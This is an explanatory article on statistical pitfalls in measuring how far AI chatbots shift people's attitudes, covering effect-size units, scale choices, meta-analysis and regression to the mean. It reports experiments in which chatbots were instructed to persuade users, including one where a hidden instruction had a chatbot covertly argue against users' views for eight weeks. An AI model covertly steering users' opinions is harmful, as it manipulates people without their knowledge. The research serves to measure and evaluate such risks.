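# Statistical pitfalls in measuring how much AI systems shift human attitudes

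## How studies measure whether an AI changed someone's mind

AI persuasion is the use of AI-written text to change what people think or do. Researchers mostly study it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They usually run survey experiments, in which they ask people for an opinion, have a model argue with them, and ask again. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. It includes only studies that measure an outcome in people, which excludes work that judges a text from its wording alone.

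Developers and researchers use these measurements to evaluate AI models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results in the model card that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares seven models from four companies with one another and with campaign advertisements. To make such comparisons, researchers must express opinions as numbers, which they can do in several defensible ways.

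### One participant, from first answer to last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom that follow the usual design closely. A participant joins through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She passes a short writing test, gives her consent and some facts about herself, and receives one political issue at random. She then answers three questions about how far she agrees with a position on that issue, from 0 to 100, and explains her view in a text box. These first answers are her baseline.

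A second random draw assigns each participant to the treatment or control group. Participants in the treatment group chat for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a stance fixed in advance. Some participants read a single written message instead. The control group has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions again, gives reasons for any change, and learns what the experiment was about.

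Suppose her average answer was 40 before the chat and 52 after it. Something other than the AI may have caused the 12-point rise. She may have read the questions more carefully the second time, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noted that some participants in its own experiment may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. Conversely, it noted that participants may have stayed close to their first answers because they had just given them.

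A control group accounts for much of this, because its members also answer twice and can drift too. If the treatment group averages 55 on the second occasion and the control group 48, the estimated effect is 7 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so comparing their second answers is fair even without the baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues use the baseline to make the estimate more precise, because people who start high tend to finish high, and adjusting for that removes some of the noise.

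Experiments give their comparison groups different tasks, and the task determines what "no effect" means. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the AI about travel, because half of the study's twelve topics concerned chatbots and merely talking to one might have changed people's views of them. Akbulut and colleagues had their comparison group flip through cards that favored one side, so an effect of zero would mean that the AI persuaded people no better than the cards did. Anthropic had participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, to see how much ratings move for reasons other than persuasion.

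Studies also differ in how they choose the side that the AI takes. Hackenburg and colleagues fixed it in advance. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran ten-minute debates in which each participant defended a randomly chosen side against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Movement towards the opponent therefore meant a rising score for some participants and a falling score for others. To make the scores comparable, the researchers replaced each answer *A*, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 6 − *A* for participants who argued in favour. If someone defended school uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, their converted score rose from 2 to 3, one step towards the opponent. The conversion keeps the answers in order, but it treats 3 as the exact middle and "agree" as the mirror image of "disagree". Salvi and colleagues call this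 a natural assumption, and it probably is, but it is still a decision about what the numbers mean, made before any statistical analysis.

### The forms an answer can take

A rating item is a question with a few ordered options, commonly five or seven, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many papers call it a Likert item, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who used the word "scale" for the combined answers to a set of such questions. A slider lets the person place a marker on a line, usually from 0 to 100. The two formats can be hard to tell apart. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a slider that stopped only at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, to rule out a neutral answer. This slider is in effect a rating item with six options, and the smallest change a participant can report is 20 points.

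Measuring an opinion with one question is unreliable, because an unusual reading of a single word can change the answer. Many researchers therefore ask several questions and combine the answers into an index. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this for universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. They asked about the general idea, a specific payment of about $1,500 a month, and the principle that every citizen should have enough to live on whether or not they work. Each of the three questions had five answer options.

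To combine the answers, they first standardised each question: they subtracted the average answer and divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. With invented figures, suppose that the three averages are 3.2, 2.8 and 3.5 and that every SD is 1.25. A person who answers 4, 3 and 4 gets

(4 − 3.2)/1.25 = 0.64, (3 − 2.8)/1.25 = 0.16, and (4 − 3.5)/1.25 = 0.40,

and the mean of these, 0.40, is her score on the index. It puts her four-tenths of an SD above the average person, taking the three questions together. Velez and colleagues then reversed the sign for anyone whom the AI was arguing *against* basic income, so that a positive movement always meant movement towards the AI's side. An index has many more possible values than a single question does and looks much more like a continuous measurement. The ingredients are still choices among five options, though,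 and standardising changes the zero and the unit without revealing anything about the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree".

A stance label is coarser, recording only whether someone is "for", "neutral" or "against". People may choose the label themselves, a coder or a model may assign it based on what they wrote, or a researcher may derive it from a rating. Velez and colleagues did the last of these when they treated the $1,500 question as an imaginary ballot, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else, including neutral people, as no votes. Akbulut and colleagues divided a 0–100 scale at 50. They called it a flip in belief when someone who began on the side opposite the AI's crossed the midpoint, and a strengthening when someone who began neutral or on the AI's side moved further toward the AI's side.

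### Order and distance

These formats share a difficulty that involves the distinction between ordinal and interval data, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens helped make standard in his 1946 classification of measurement scales. Data are ordinal when the order of the values is known but the spacing is not. For example, finishing places in a race show the order of the runners but not how far apart they finished. Data are interval when equal differences between values represent equal amounts. Temperature in Celsius is interval because the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C.

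At face value, answers to a rating item are ordinal. "Somewhat agree" lies between "neither" and "strongly agree", but the question doesn't specify how far it is from each. Numbering the answers 1 to 5 is a convention, and 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20 would preserve the order just as well. Switching to those numbers would change the average but not the share of people who answer "somewhat agree" or higher.

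Slider responses are harder to classify. Researchers nearly always treat them as interval data, which assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in opinion. That assumption may not hold for a slider with 101 positions, because moving from 50 to 60 may take only a small change of opinion, while moving from 90 to 100 may mean giving up one's last doubt. The classification also depends on what the number is meant to measure. In the finance part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Every 10-point difference there is $100, so the answers are interval data as sums of money, but they may not be as measures of how firmly someone believes in the risky fund.

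The missing distances matter most when researchers compare groups. A treatment group and a control group might each have 100 people. Compared with the control group, the treatment group has ten fewer people at "strongly disagree" and ten more at "somewhat disagree", but also ten fewer at "strongly agree" and ten more at "somewhat agree". Whether the treatment group is more in favour overall depends on how the distance between the two "disagree" options compares with the distance between the two "agree" options, and the order of the options doesn't show this. Researchers who score the options 1 to 5 assume that the steps are equal, so the two differences cancel exactly.

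*Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a blog post on statistics, makes a more general version of this argument. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, any consistent rule for ranking all possible sets of answers is equivalent to giving each set a single number, and that number determines how trade-offs like the one above are settled. The post is equally critical of the idea that ordinal methods avoid the problem. An analyst who declines to weigh the options must assume either that no such trade-off arises or that it does not matter how it is settled. That assumption can be reasonable, but it is strong, so dropping the average does not guarantee a safer analysis.

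### The attitude behind the answer

Statisticians often assume that a continuous attitude lies behind ordinal answers. In this model, a person's opinion is a point on a line, say ten centimetres long, that runs from complete opposition at the left end to complete support at the right. Researchers can't observe this point, which is called the latent attitude. Four marks, called thresholds, divide the line into five stretches, one for each answer option, and the person gives the answer whose stretch contains her point. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If they are at 2, 4.5, 5.5 and 8 centimetres, the neutral stretch in the middle is only one centimetre wide.

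Now let an AI argue with three people:

| Person | Latent attitude before and after (cm) | Real movement (cm) | Answer before and after | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.4 → 5.6 | 0.2 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4.6 → 7.9 | 3.3 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| Carla | 5.6 → 7.9 | 2.3 | 4 → 4 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both went from 3 to 4, although Ben's opinion moved more than sixteen times as far. Carla's opinion moved more than ten times as far as Ana's, yet she appears in the data as someone the AI failed to persuade. This is less of a problem across thousands of participants. Their opinions lie at many different points along the line, so a general movement to the right changes the share who choose each option. A statistical model can use those shares to estimate where the thresholds lie and how far the group has moved.

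The latent-attitude model rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that people share the same thresholds, but one person may save "strongly agree" for matters of conscience while another uses it freely. The second is that people already have a settled opinion to move, and researchers often choose topics on which this is doubtful. Anthropic picked emerging issues, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, because it expected people to hold less hardened views on them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans are unlikely to have a firm opinion on it. On such topics, participants may make up their first answer on the spot, in which case the latent attitude is better understood as a useful device than as a fact about their minds.

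### What published evaluations record and report

Methods vary widely across five well-known evaluations. Anthropic's evaluation is now mainly of historical interest because its participants read a single argument of about 250 words and did not talk with the model.

| Study | How people answered | Main reported statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | One rating item, 1 to 7 | Average of second answer minus first |
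| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | One rating item, 1 to 5 | Change in the odds of a higher answer after the debate, relative to debates between humans |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Three questions, 0 to 100 | Difference between treatment and control averages, in percentage points |
| Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) | One answer, 0 to 100, cut at 50 | Odds ratio for a strengthened or flipped belief, relative to the cards |
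| Velez and colleagues (2026) | Index of three rating items, each 1 to 5 | Difference between group averages, in SDs |

No two rows share both a format and a statistic, so the headline numbers cannot be compared directly. A single study can also analyse the same data in more than one way. *Tailored Truths* (2025) summarised one set of ratings both as the average shift and as the share of people who shifted towards the AI's side. A persuader who moves a few people a long way can produce a large average shift even though the share is small, and the reverse can happen with one who nudges many people slightly. Salvi and colleagues chose a model for ordered answers because their outcome was ordinal, then repeated the analysis with an ordinary linear regression, which they considered less appropriate but easier to interpret.

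Readers of any finding about AI persuasion should ask whether it would still hold if the researchers had scored the same answers differently or fitted a different statistical model. The answer may differ depending on whether the claim is that the AI moved people at all, that it moved them in a certain direction, that one AI model persuades better than another, or that some people are easier to move than others. For example, a study can reliably show the direction of an effect but not its size. An estimate of size that is reliable for the whole sample can still mislead when used to compare people who began near the middle of the scale with people who began near its end.

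## Choosing the effect and the unit to report

Before estimating an effect, researchers must define it by deciding whose attitudes count, when to measure them, what to compare them with, and in which unit to express the difference. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used one of the simplest definitions. In 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on a policy, some after reading a short message by a person or a language model and some after reading nothing. The effect was the average answer of those who had read a message minus the average answer of those who had not. Other studies have changed each part of this definition, and the size of the effect changes with it.

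### Whose attitude, when, and compared with what

The same kind of conversation can affect different groups of people quite differently. Before their main study of basic income, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot with 1,000 people from Prolific. One conversation moved participants' attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. In the main study, with registered voters who had already used the researchers' chatbot for weeks, one conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. The effect was 0.42 SD among people who initially supported basic income and 0.22 SD among those who initially opposed it. About 60% of the participants were initial supporters, so a sample with more opponents would probably have produced a smaller average.

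Studies usually measure attitudes straight after people have used the AI system. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most experiments treat persuasion as a short-term change of attitude, and they want researchers to follow behaviour and lasting changes of belief as well. The estimate shrank over time in a second pilot by Velez and colleagues, who instructed a chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. The instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD while it was active and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers had removed it, the estimate was 0.03 SD, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. The comparison group used a chatbot that gave both sides, so the effect might have been larger or smaller against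 people who had heard nothing about social media.

Researchers can measure behaviour as well as attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised support for a petition by 0.15 SD and support for the organisation behind it by 0.18 SD. They also raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across the experimental conditions, so ranking AI models by attitude change may not predict which model gets the most signatures.

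### One set of answers in five units

Suppose these choices are settled and 2,000 people answer one question about a policy after the experiment. Half of them have talked with a persuasive AI, and the other half are in the control group. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Control | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 200 | 190 |
| 2, somewhat disagree | 250 | 170 |
| 3, neither | 200 | 200 |
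| 4, somewhat agree | 200 | 260 |
| 5, strongly agree | 150 | 180 |

The *mean shift* is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The control group averages 2.85 and the AI group 3.07, so the AI raised the average by 0.22 points, or about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring options.

The *standardised effect* divides that difference by an SD. The SD is 1.35 in the control group and 1.38 in the AI group. Combining the two gives 1.37, and 0.22/1.37 = 0.16 SD.

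Reporting the *share holding a view* requires choosing which answers count as holding it. If answers 4 and 5 count as support, the share rises from 35% to 44%, or by 9 percentage points. A press release could also say that the AI produced 26% more supporters, because 44 is 26% larger than 35.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of support, meaning the number of supporters for each non-supporter. The odds are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 in the control group and 0.44/0.56 = 0.79 in the AI group, so the odds ratio is 1.46. Readers often take this to mean that support became 46% more common, but it became 26% more common. These two percentages are close only when the outcome is rare.

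The last unit is the *chance that a random treated person scores above a random control*, which statisticians call the probability of superiority. When one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the AI group gives the higher answer in 44.6% of pairs, the same answer in 20.0% and the lower answer in 35.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 44.6 + 10.0 = 54.6%, where 50% would mean no difference. This unit uses only the order of the answers, so it would stay at 54.6% if someone renumbered the options 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20. But because it compares two different people, it does not mean that the AI raised the answers of 54.6% of those who talked with it.

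| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.22 points |
| Standardised effect | 0.16 SD |
| Share in support | +9 percentage points (35% to 44%) |
| Odds ratio for support | 1.46 |
| Chance of scoring higher, ties counting half | 54.6% |

All five are correct. Readers may well find 0.16 SD trivial and an odds ratio of 1.46 impressive, though nothing in the data justifies reacting to them differently.

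On a question scored 1 to 5, the mean shift equals the sum of the changes in the shares answering 2 or higher, 3 or higher, 4 or higher, and 5. In the example, these shares rise by 1, 9, 9, and 3 percentage points, which add up to 22 points, or a mean shift of 0.22. This always holds because the mean is 1 plus the sum of the four shares. The mean shift therefore combines the changes at all four cutoffs, while a single share reports the change at only one. If the analyst had counted only "strongly agree" as support, the reported change would have been 3 points instead of 9.

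### What goes into a standard deviation

A standardised effect depends on the SD of a particular group's answers to a particular question, so it is less universal than its lack of a visible unit suggests. If the people in the example had been more divided, with an SD of 1.6, the same 0.22-point shift would have been 0.14 SD. Unreliable questions also spread the answers out, which makes a given shift look smaller in SD units.

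Some researchers divide by the SD of people's *changes* instead of the SD of their answers. Changes often vary less, because first and second answers are correlated. If both sets of answers have the same SD and correlate at 0.8, the SD of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63 times the SD of the answers. The shift of 0.22 points then becomes 0.25 SD. Papers do not always make clear which SD they used, so 0.25 in one paper and 0.16 in another may be the same result.

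An effect that is small in standard deviations can still be a substantial share of the persuasion being studied. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether warning people about an AI's political bias would make it less persuasive. In a pilot, an AI had moved people by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale, with an SD of 1.43. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a reduction of 0.15 SD, which is very small by common rules of thumb. But that is 0.15 × 1.43 = 0.21 points, or roughly a quarter of the AI's original effect. The researchers write that they have no scientific justification for this threshold, and few other researchers could justify theirs.

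Dividing the change by the person's own starting answer is riskier. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such an index for a chatbot that argued for a higher rating if a person's first rating was below 5 and a lower one if it was above 5. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/2 = 1.00, while someone who moves from 8 to 6 scores (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25, although both moved two points in the direction the chatbot argued for. Percentages of a starting value make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as money or weight, but a moral rating probably doesn't have one.

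### Eight weeks of stealth and one open conversation

Velez and colleagues reported two very different kinds of persuasion in three of these units, so their experiment is a good test of the units. They built a chatbot platform, let registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota get used to it for four weeks, and then randomised 3,160 people. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue, in a sentence or two, against the person's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 used an unmodified chatbot.

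After eight weeks, everyone answered the three questions about basic income described earlier. Then, within the same survey, a randomly chosen part of the group with the unmodified chatbot (632 people at the outset) talked with an AI that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

| | Index of three questions, in SDs | Points on the 1–5 scale | Imaginary votes for the AI's side |
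|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.05 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.49 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The stealth effect in SDs is only just statistically significant, on a preregistered one-sided test. The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth in both SDs and points. It had twenty-one times the effect in votes, but that ratio is close to meaningless because the stealth effect, estimated at 1 percentage point, could easily be zero or 3.

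The votes are also a separate measurement, not a conversion of the other two columns. They come only from the $1,500 question, which the researchers treated as an imaginary ballot, counting a neutral answer as a no. An AI that moves a supporter to "neutral" therefore changes her vote from yes to no, while one that moves an opponent to "neutral" leaves her vote unchanged. Most participants began as supporters, so for most of them becoming neutral was enough to change their vote.

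Counting neutral answers as non-support is defensible for a ballot, since a proposal needs votes in favor, but real voters who feel neutral might abstain. Velez and colleagues did not specify in advance how they would divide the answers, and they label the analysis post hoc. The link between means and shares allows a rough check. If the $1,500 question moved about as much as the whole index, the changes at the four dividing lines would add up to about 49 percentage points, an average of about 12 each. The change between "neutral" and "support" was 21 points, which suggests that people crossed that line especially often. Another dividing line would probably have shown a smaller change.

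Researchers must also decide what counts as the treatment. The figure of 0.034 SD is the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being *assigned* to the altered chatbot, whether or not it ever mentioned basic income. In 40% of cases it never did. Assignment raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 estimates the effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment, which is 0.068 SD using the unrounded figures. This estimate is valid only if the hidden instruction influenced opinions solely through those conversations and never prevented one that would otherwise have happened. Both assumptions seem reasonable here.

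Which figure to report depends on the question. If a regulator wants to know what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions, the figure is 0.034 SD, because the rarity of openings is part of what limits the company. If a psychologist wants to know how strongly a passing argument affects the person who reads it, 0.068 SD is closer. That figure is also fairer to compare with the 0.36 SD of the overt conversation, which took place inside the survey and so reached nearly everyone assigned to it. The overt conversation's effect was about five times as large as 0.068 SD, whereas using 0.034 SD would give a ratio of about ten.

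Even this comparison mixes different delays, since people rated their views minutes after the overt chat but often days or weeks after a stealth argument. Among those who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099 SD. This result is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup, but it is what one would expect if the effects of brief arguments fade.

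### Points on a slider and people who change sides

The unit can cause even more confusion when an attitude scale runs from 0 to 100. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100 on three questions, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The participant then had a text conversation with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

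The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. To give them an advantage, the researchers let them choose the issues, gave them three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI's lead was 8.2 points over ordinary crowd workers, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 over professional canvassers.

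The paper also reports that, among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Overall, AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of these opponents than humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues write "pp", for percentage points, after both this figure and the 4.6, but the 4.6 is a distance on a slider rather than a share of people. It also covers all participants, not only opponents, and compares AI with elite debaters rather than with human persuaders generally.

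A rise of one point on a slider is not the same as one percent of people changing their minds. In each of the following cases, 100 people move by an average of 5 points, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter:

| What happens | Average shift | Change in supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 60 to 65 | 5 points | 0 percentage points |
| Everyone moves from 48 to 53 | 5 points | 100 percentage points |
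| Five people move from 0 to 100, the rest stay put | 5 points | 5 percentage points |

The slider happens to agree with the head count only in the last case. The link between means and shares still holds on a slider, but with 100 dividing lines instead of four. A mean shift of 4.6 points is the *average* change, in percentage points, in the share of people at or above each line. The change at the line that separates opponents from supporters can be far larger or smaller. How to read a mean shift also depends on the possible answers. On the six-position slider in *The persuasive power of large language models*, where the smallest move is 20 points, an average shift of 4.6 could come from 23 people in every 100 moving up one position.

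A modest lead in points can become a large lead in conversions. If opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 50 on a 100-point scale, a human persuader who moves each of them by 7 points converts everyone who started above 43, which is 14% of opponents. AI that moves each of them by 14 points converts everyone who started above 36, or 28%. AI's lead of 7 points becomes a lead of 14 percentage points because the opponents all fit into half of the scale, so each point holds 2% of them. In the real data, opponents were not spread so evenly, people moved by different amounts, and AI's lead was larger among those who began less favourable. The calculation still gives about the right order of magnitude, which suggests that the two published figures are consistent with each other.

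Readers who prefer SDs can estimate the conversion from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which also averaged three attitude sliders from 0 to 100. Its answers had an SD of 25.7 before the conversation and 27.1 after it. If the British answers were about equally spread out, a lead of 4.6 points is 0.17 or 0.18 SD, about the same as the effect in the invented example of 2,000 people.

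Hackenburg and colleagues used the same abbreviation for money in their fourth experiment. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised donations by 14.7 "pp" more than professional canvassers did. Each point is a penny per person, so equal differences are equal amounts of money. The researchers split the result into two parts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and donors gave 12.9 pence more. The second comparison is less secure because it includes only donors, and AI may have attracted a different sort of donor, which random assignment cannot correct.

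In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference in points is a better summary here than the ratio. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of its effect to the human one rose from 1.8 to almost five, because both effects nearly vanished and the human one came closer to zero. Reported alone, the ratio would suggest that AI's advantage had grown. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect of either AI or canvassers on a new donation about four and a half months later.

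### Pooling studies that used different units

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires a common unit. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons. Nine comparisons used a 5-point scale, two a 101-point scale and one a yes-or-no outcome. The studies did not report standardised effects, so the researchers used means, SDs and test statistics to calculate Hedges' *g* for each comparison. Hedges' *g* is a difference in means divided by an SD, with a small-sample correction that is negligible in samples this large.

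The pooled result was *g* = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. This does not mean that AI failed to persuade, because the studies compared it with human persuaders rather than with no message. Three of the seven studies tested only GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much older than any of the models that faced the debaters.

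Hölbling and colleagues pooled their studies into a single number, which assumes that one SD represents the same amount of persuasion in every study. That is a strong assumption because the outcomes differed. Most were attitudes to policies, but one was whether people in a quiz chose the answer that the persuader recommended, and two were ratings of how effective a message seemed, which may not involve any change of mind. The researchers recognised the problem and chose from each study the outcome closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, using perceived effectiveness only where a study offered nothing else. Calculating means and SDs from a 5-point scale also assumes that its options are evenly spaced.

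There are at least two standard ways to convert yes-or-no outcomes into SDs. One codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, then divides the difference in shares by the SD of those zeros and ones. The other assumes a latent attitude behind the answer and multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. In the invented example, where support rises from 35% to 44%, the first method gives 0.18 SD and the second 0.21. The original five-point answers gave 0.16, so a meta-analyst could enter the same experiment at any of these three values, depending on how its researchers had reported it.

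Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the seven studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their statistical model allows for this by assuming that the true effect varies from study to study, and it estimates the average. It cannot separate variation in persuasiveness from variation in the measuring scales, because each study used a different AI, topic and set of questions.

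A second analysis of the same question gave a different result. For *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds papers, extracts their results and pools them. Its pooled effect was *g* = 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226, which suggests that AI is more persuasive than its comparison groups, whereas the earlier analysis showed no clear difference. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the papers that each review found, and one of the eight studies their system included was about preferences for messages and did not belong there. Selection is not the whole explanation, though. For the seven effects in both reviews, the two sets of standardised values correlated at only 0.69, presumably because the reviews took different figures from the same papers or converted them differently. Taherinezhad and colleagues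 nevertheless count the two pooled results as close agreement, since they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier reanalyses. That tolerance is very generous for AI persuasion, because it is larger than the whole effect in the invented example and probably larger than AI's lead over world-class debaters.

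## Control groups and starting opinions

Many effects in this field are only a few points on a 100-point scale, and a poor comparison can produce a difference of that size without any persuasion. A before-and-after difference shows that answers changed, but not how much they would have changed without the AI.

### The same experiment with and without a comparison group

An experiment before Canada's 2025 federal election shows how much this matters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had some participants talk with an AI that favoured Mark Carney and others with one that favoured his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Participants also rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100%. After talking with the pro-Carney AI, Carney supporters who had started below 100% raised their rating by 5.4 points, while those who had started at 100% lowered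 theirs by 1.2. At face value, the AI made hesitant supporters more likely to vote and certain ones slightly less likely.

However, people at 100% could only stay or fall, and the people below 100% included some who had given a lower answer than they usually would. In the randomised comparison, with the AI's standard instructions, Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney AI ended only 0.45 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Poilievre AI (95% confidence interval −1.75 to 2.65). That figure covers all Carney supporters, so the AI may still have mobilised those who started lower. There is weak evidence in the data that it did, but the before-and-after rise of 5.4 points can't establish this.

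Even a randomised comparison may not isolate the effect of persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a warning and others did not, and then everyone talked with a persuasive AI. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of the warning, but it can't measure how far the AI moved people because both groups talked with it. The Canadian comparison measures the gap between two opposing persuaders, which could be twice the effect of either one alone.

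A control group that chats with an AI about something neutral comes closest to isolating the effect of persuasion, but it leaves fewer participants for the treatment group. *DeliberationBench* assigned only a quarter of its participants to such a chat, which left more conversations for comparing its six AI models. With the same number of participants, that split makes the standard error of the treatment effect (its typical chance error) about 15% larger than an even split would.

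### When the AI argues against the first answer

In many studies, the AI argues against each person's starting opinion. Researchers then flip the scale for people who started in favour, as Salvi and colleagues did. On a 0–100 slider, for example, 80 becomes 20.

Suppose a participant has no view on the issue, and the slider offers 40 and 60 but nothing in between. She tosses a coin to choose her answer both before and after the conversation, and the AI argues against whichever side she picks first. If her second answer differs from her first, she is recorded as moving 20 points towards the AI's position, whether she went from 40 to 60 or from 60 to 40. If the coin lands the same way twice, her change is zero. Her recorded change is never negative and averages 10 points, even though the AI had no influence on her.

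This is an extreme case of regression to the mean. An answer reflects a lasting opinion plus passing influences, such as mood or a hasty reading of the question. Among people who answer 80, passing influences have raised more answers than they have lowered. Those influences are mostly gone when people answer a second time, so the group's average falls.

To see the size of the problem, suppose that an AI persuades nobody. First and second answers both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 50 and an SD of 25, and they correlate at 0.8. (A few of these imaginary answers fall beyond the ends of the slider, which makes little difference.)

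1. The average distance between a first answer and 50 is 25 × √(2/π) = 19.9 points. The flip puts everyone's first answer below 50, so the flipped average is 50 − 19.9 = 30.1.
2. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal SDs, people keep on average 0.8 of their distance from 50. Those who answered 80 average 74 the second time, and those who answered 20 average 26.
3. The average distance left is 0.8 × 19.9 = 16.0 points, so the flipped second average is 34.0.

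The average has risen 4 points towards the AI's position, even though the AI had no effect. For any correlation *r*, the false effect on this slider is (1 − *r*) × 19.9. It would be 8 points at a correlation of 0.6 and 1.2 points at 0.94, the correlation in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken AI conversations.

Real answers may drift inwards more than this formula predicts. *The Geometry of Belief Change* (Epstein, 2025), a master's thesis, analyses more than 70,000 pairs of answers from three surveys. Second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, by more than regression to the mean seemed to explain. Epstein suggests that people respond to how much room they have left on the scale. The explanation may be simpler, since random errors at the end of a scale can only move answers inwards, and participants in the largest survey had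 read new facts between their two answers.

A randomised control group removes the false effect if researchers record which side the AI *would* have taken with each control participant and flip the scale by the same rule. The control group then also rises from 30 to 34. If the AI adds 6 points, the treatment group ends at 40, and subtracting 34 gives the correct effect. Without the flip, the control group would average 50 both times. Its answers would look stable, and subtracting its change of zero would leave an effect of 10 points.

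In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, each of the 53 participants discussed four moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. On a nine-point scale, ratings that started below 5 rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and ratings that started above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. The average for the neutral scenarios stayed at 5.4, but it combines high and low first ratings, which would regress toward the mean in opposite directions and cancel out. A fairer comparison would use neutral scenarios that started equally low or equally high. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The rise from 3.2 to 4.4 is probably too large to come from regression alone, but the evidence that the chatbot caused the smaller fall depends more on those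 analyses.

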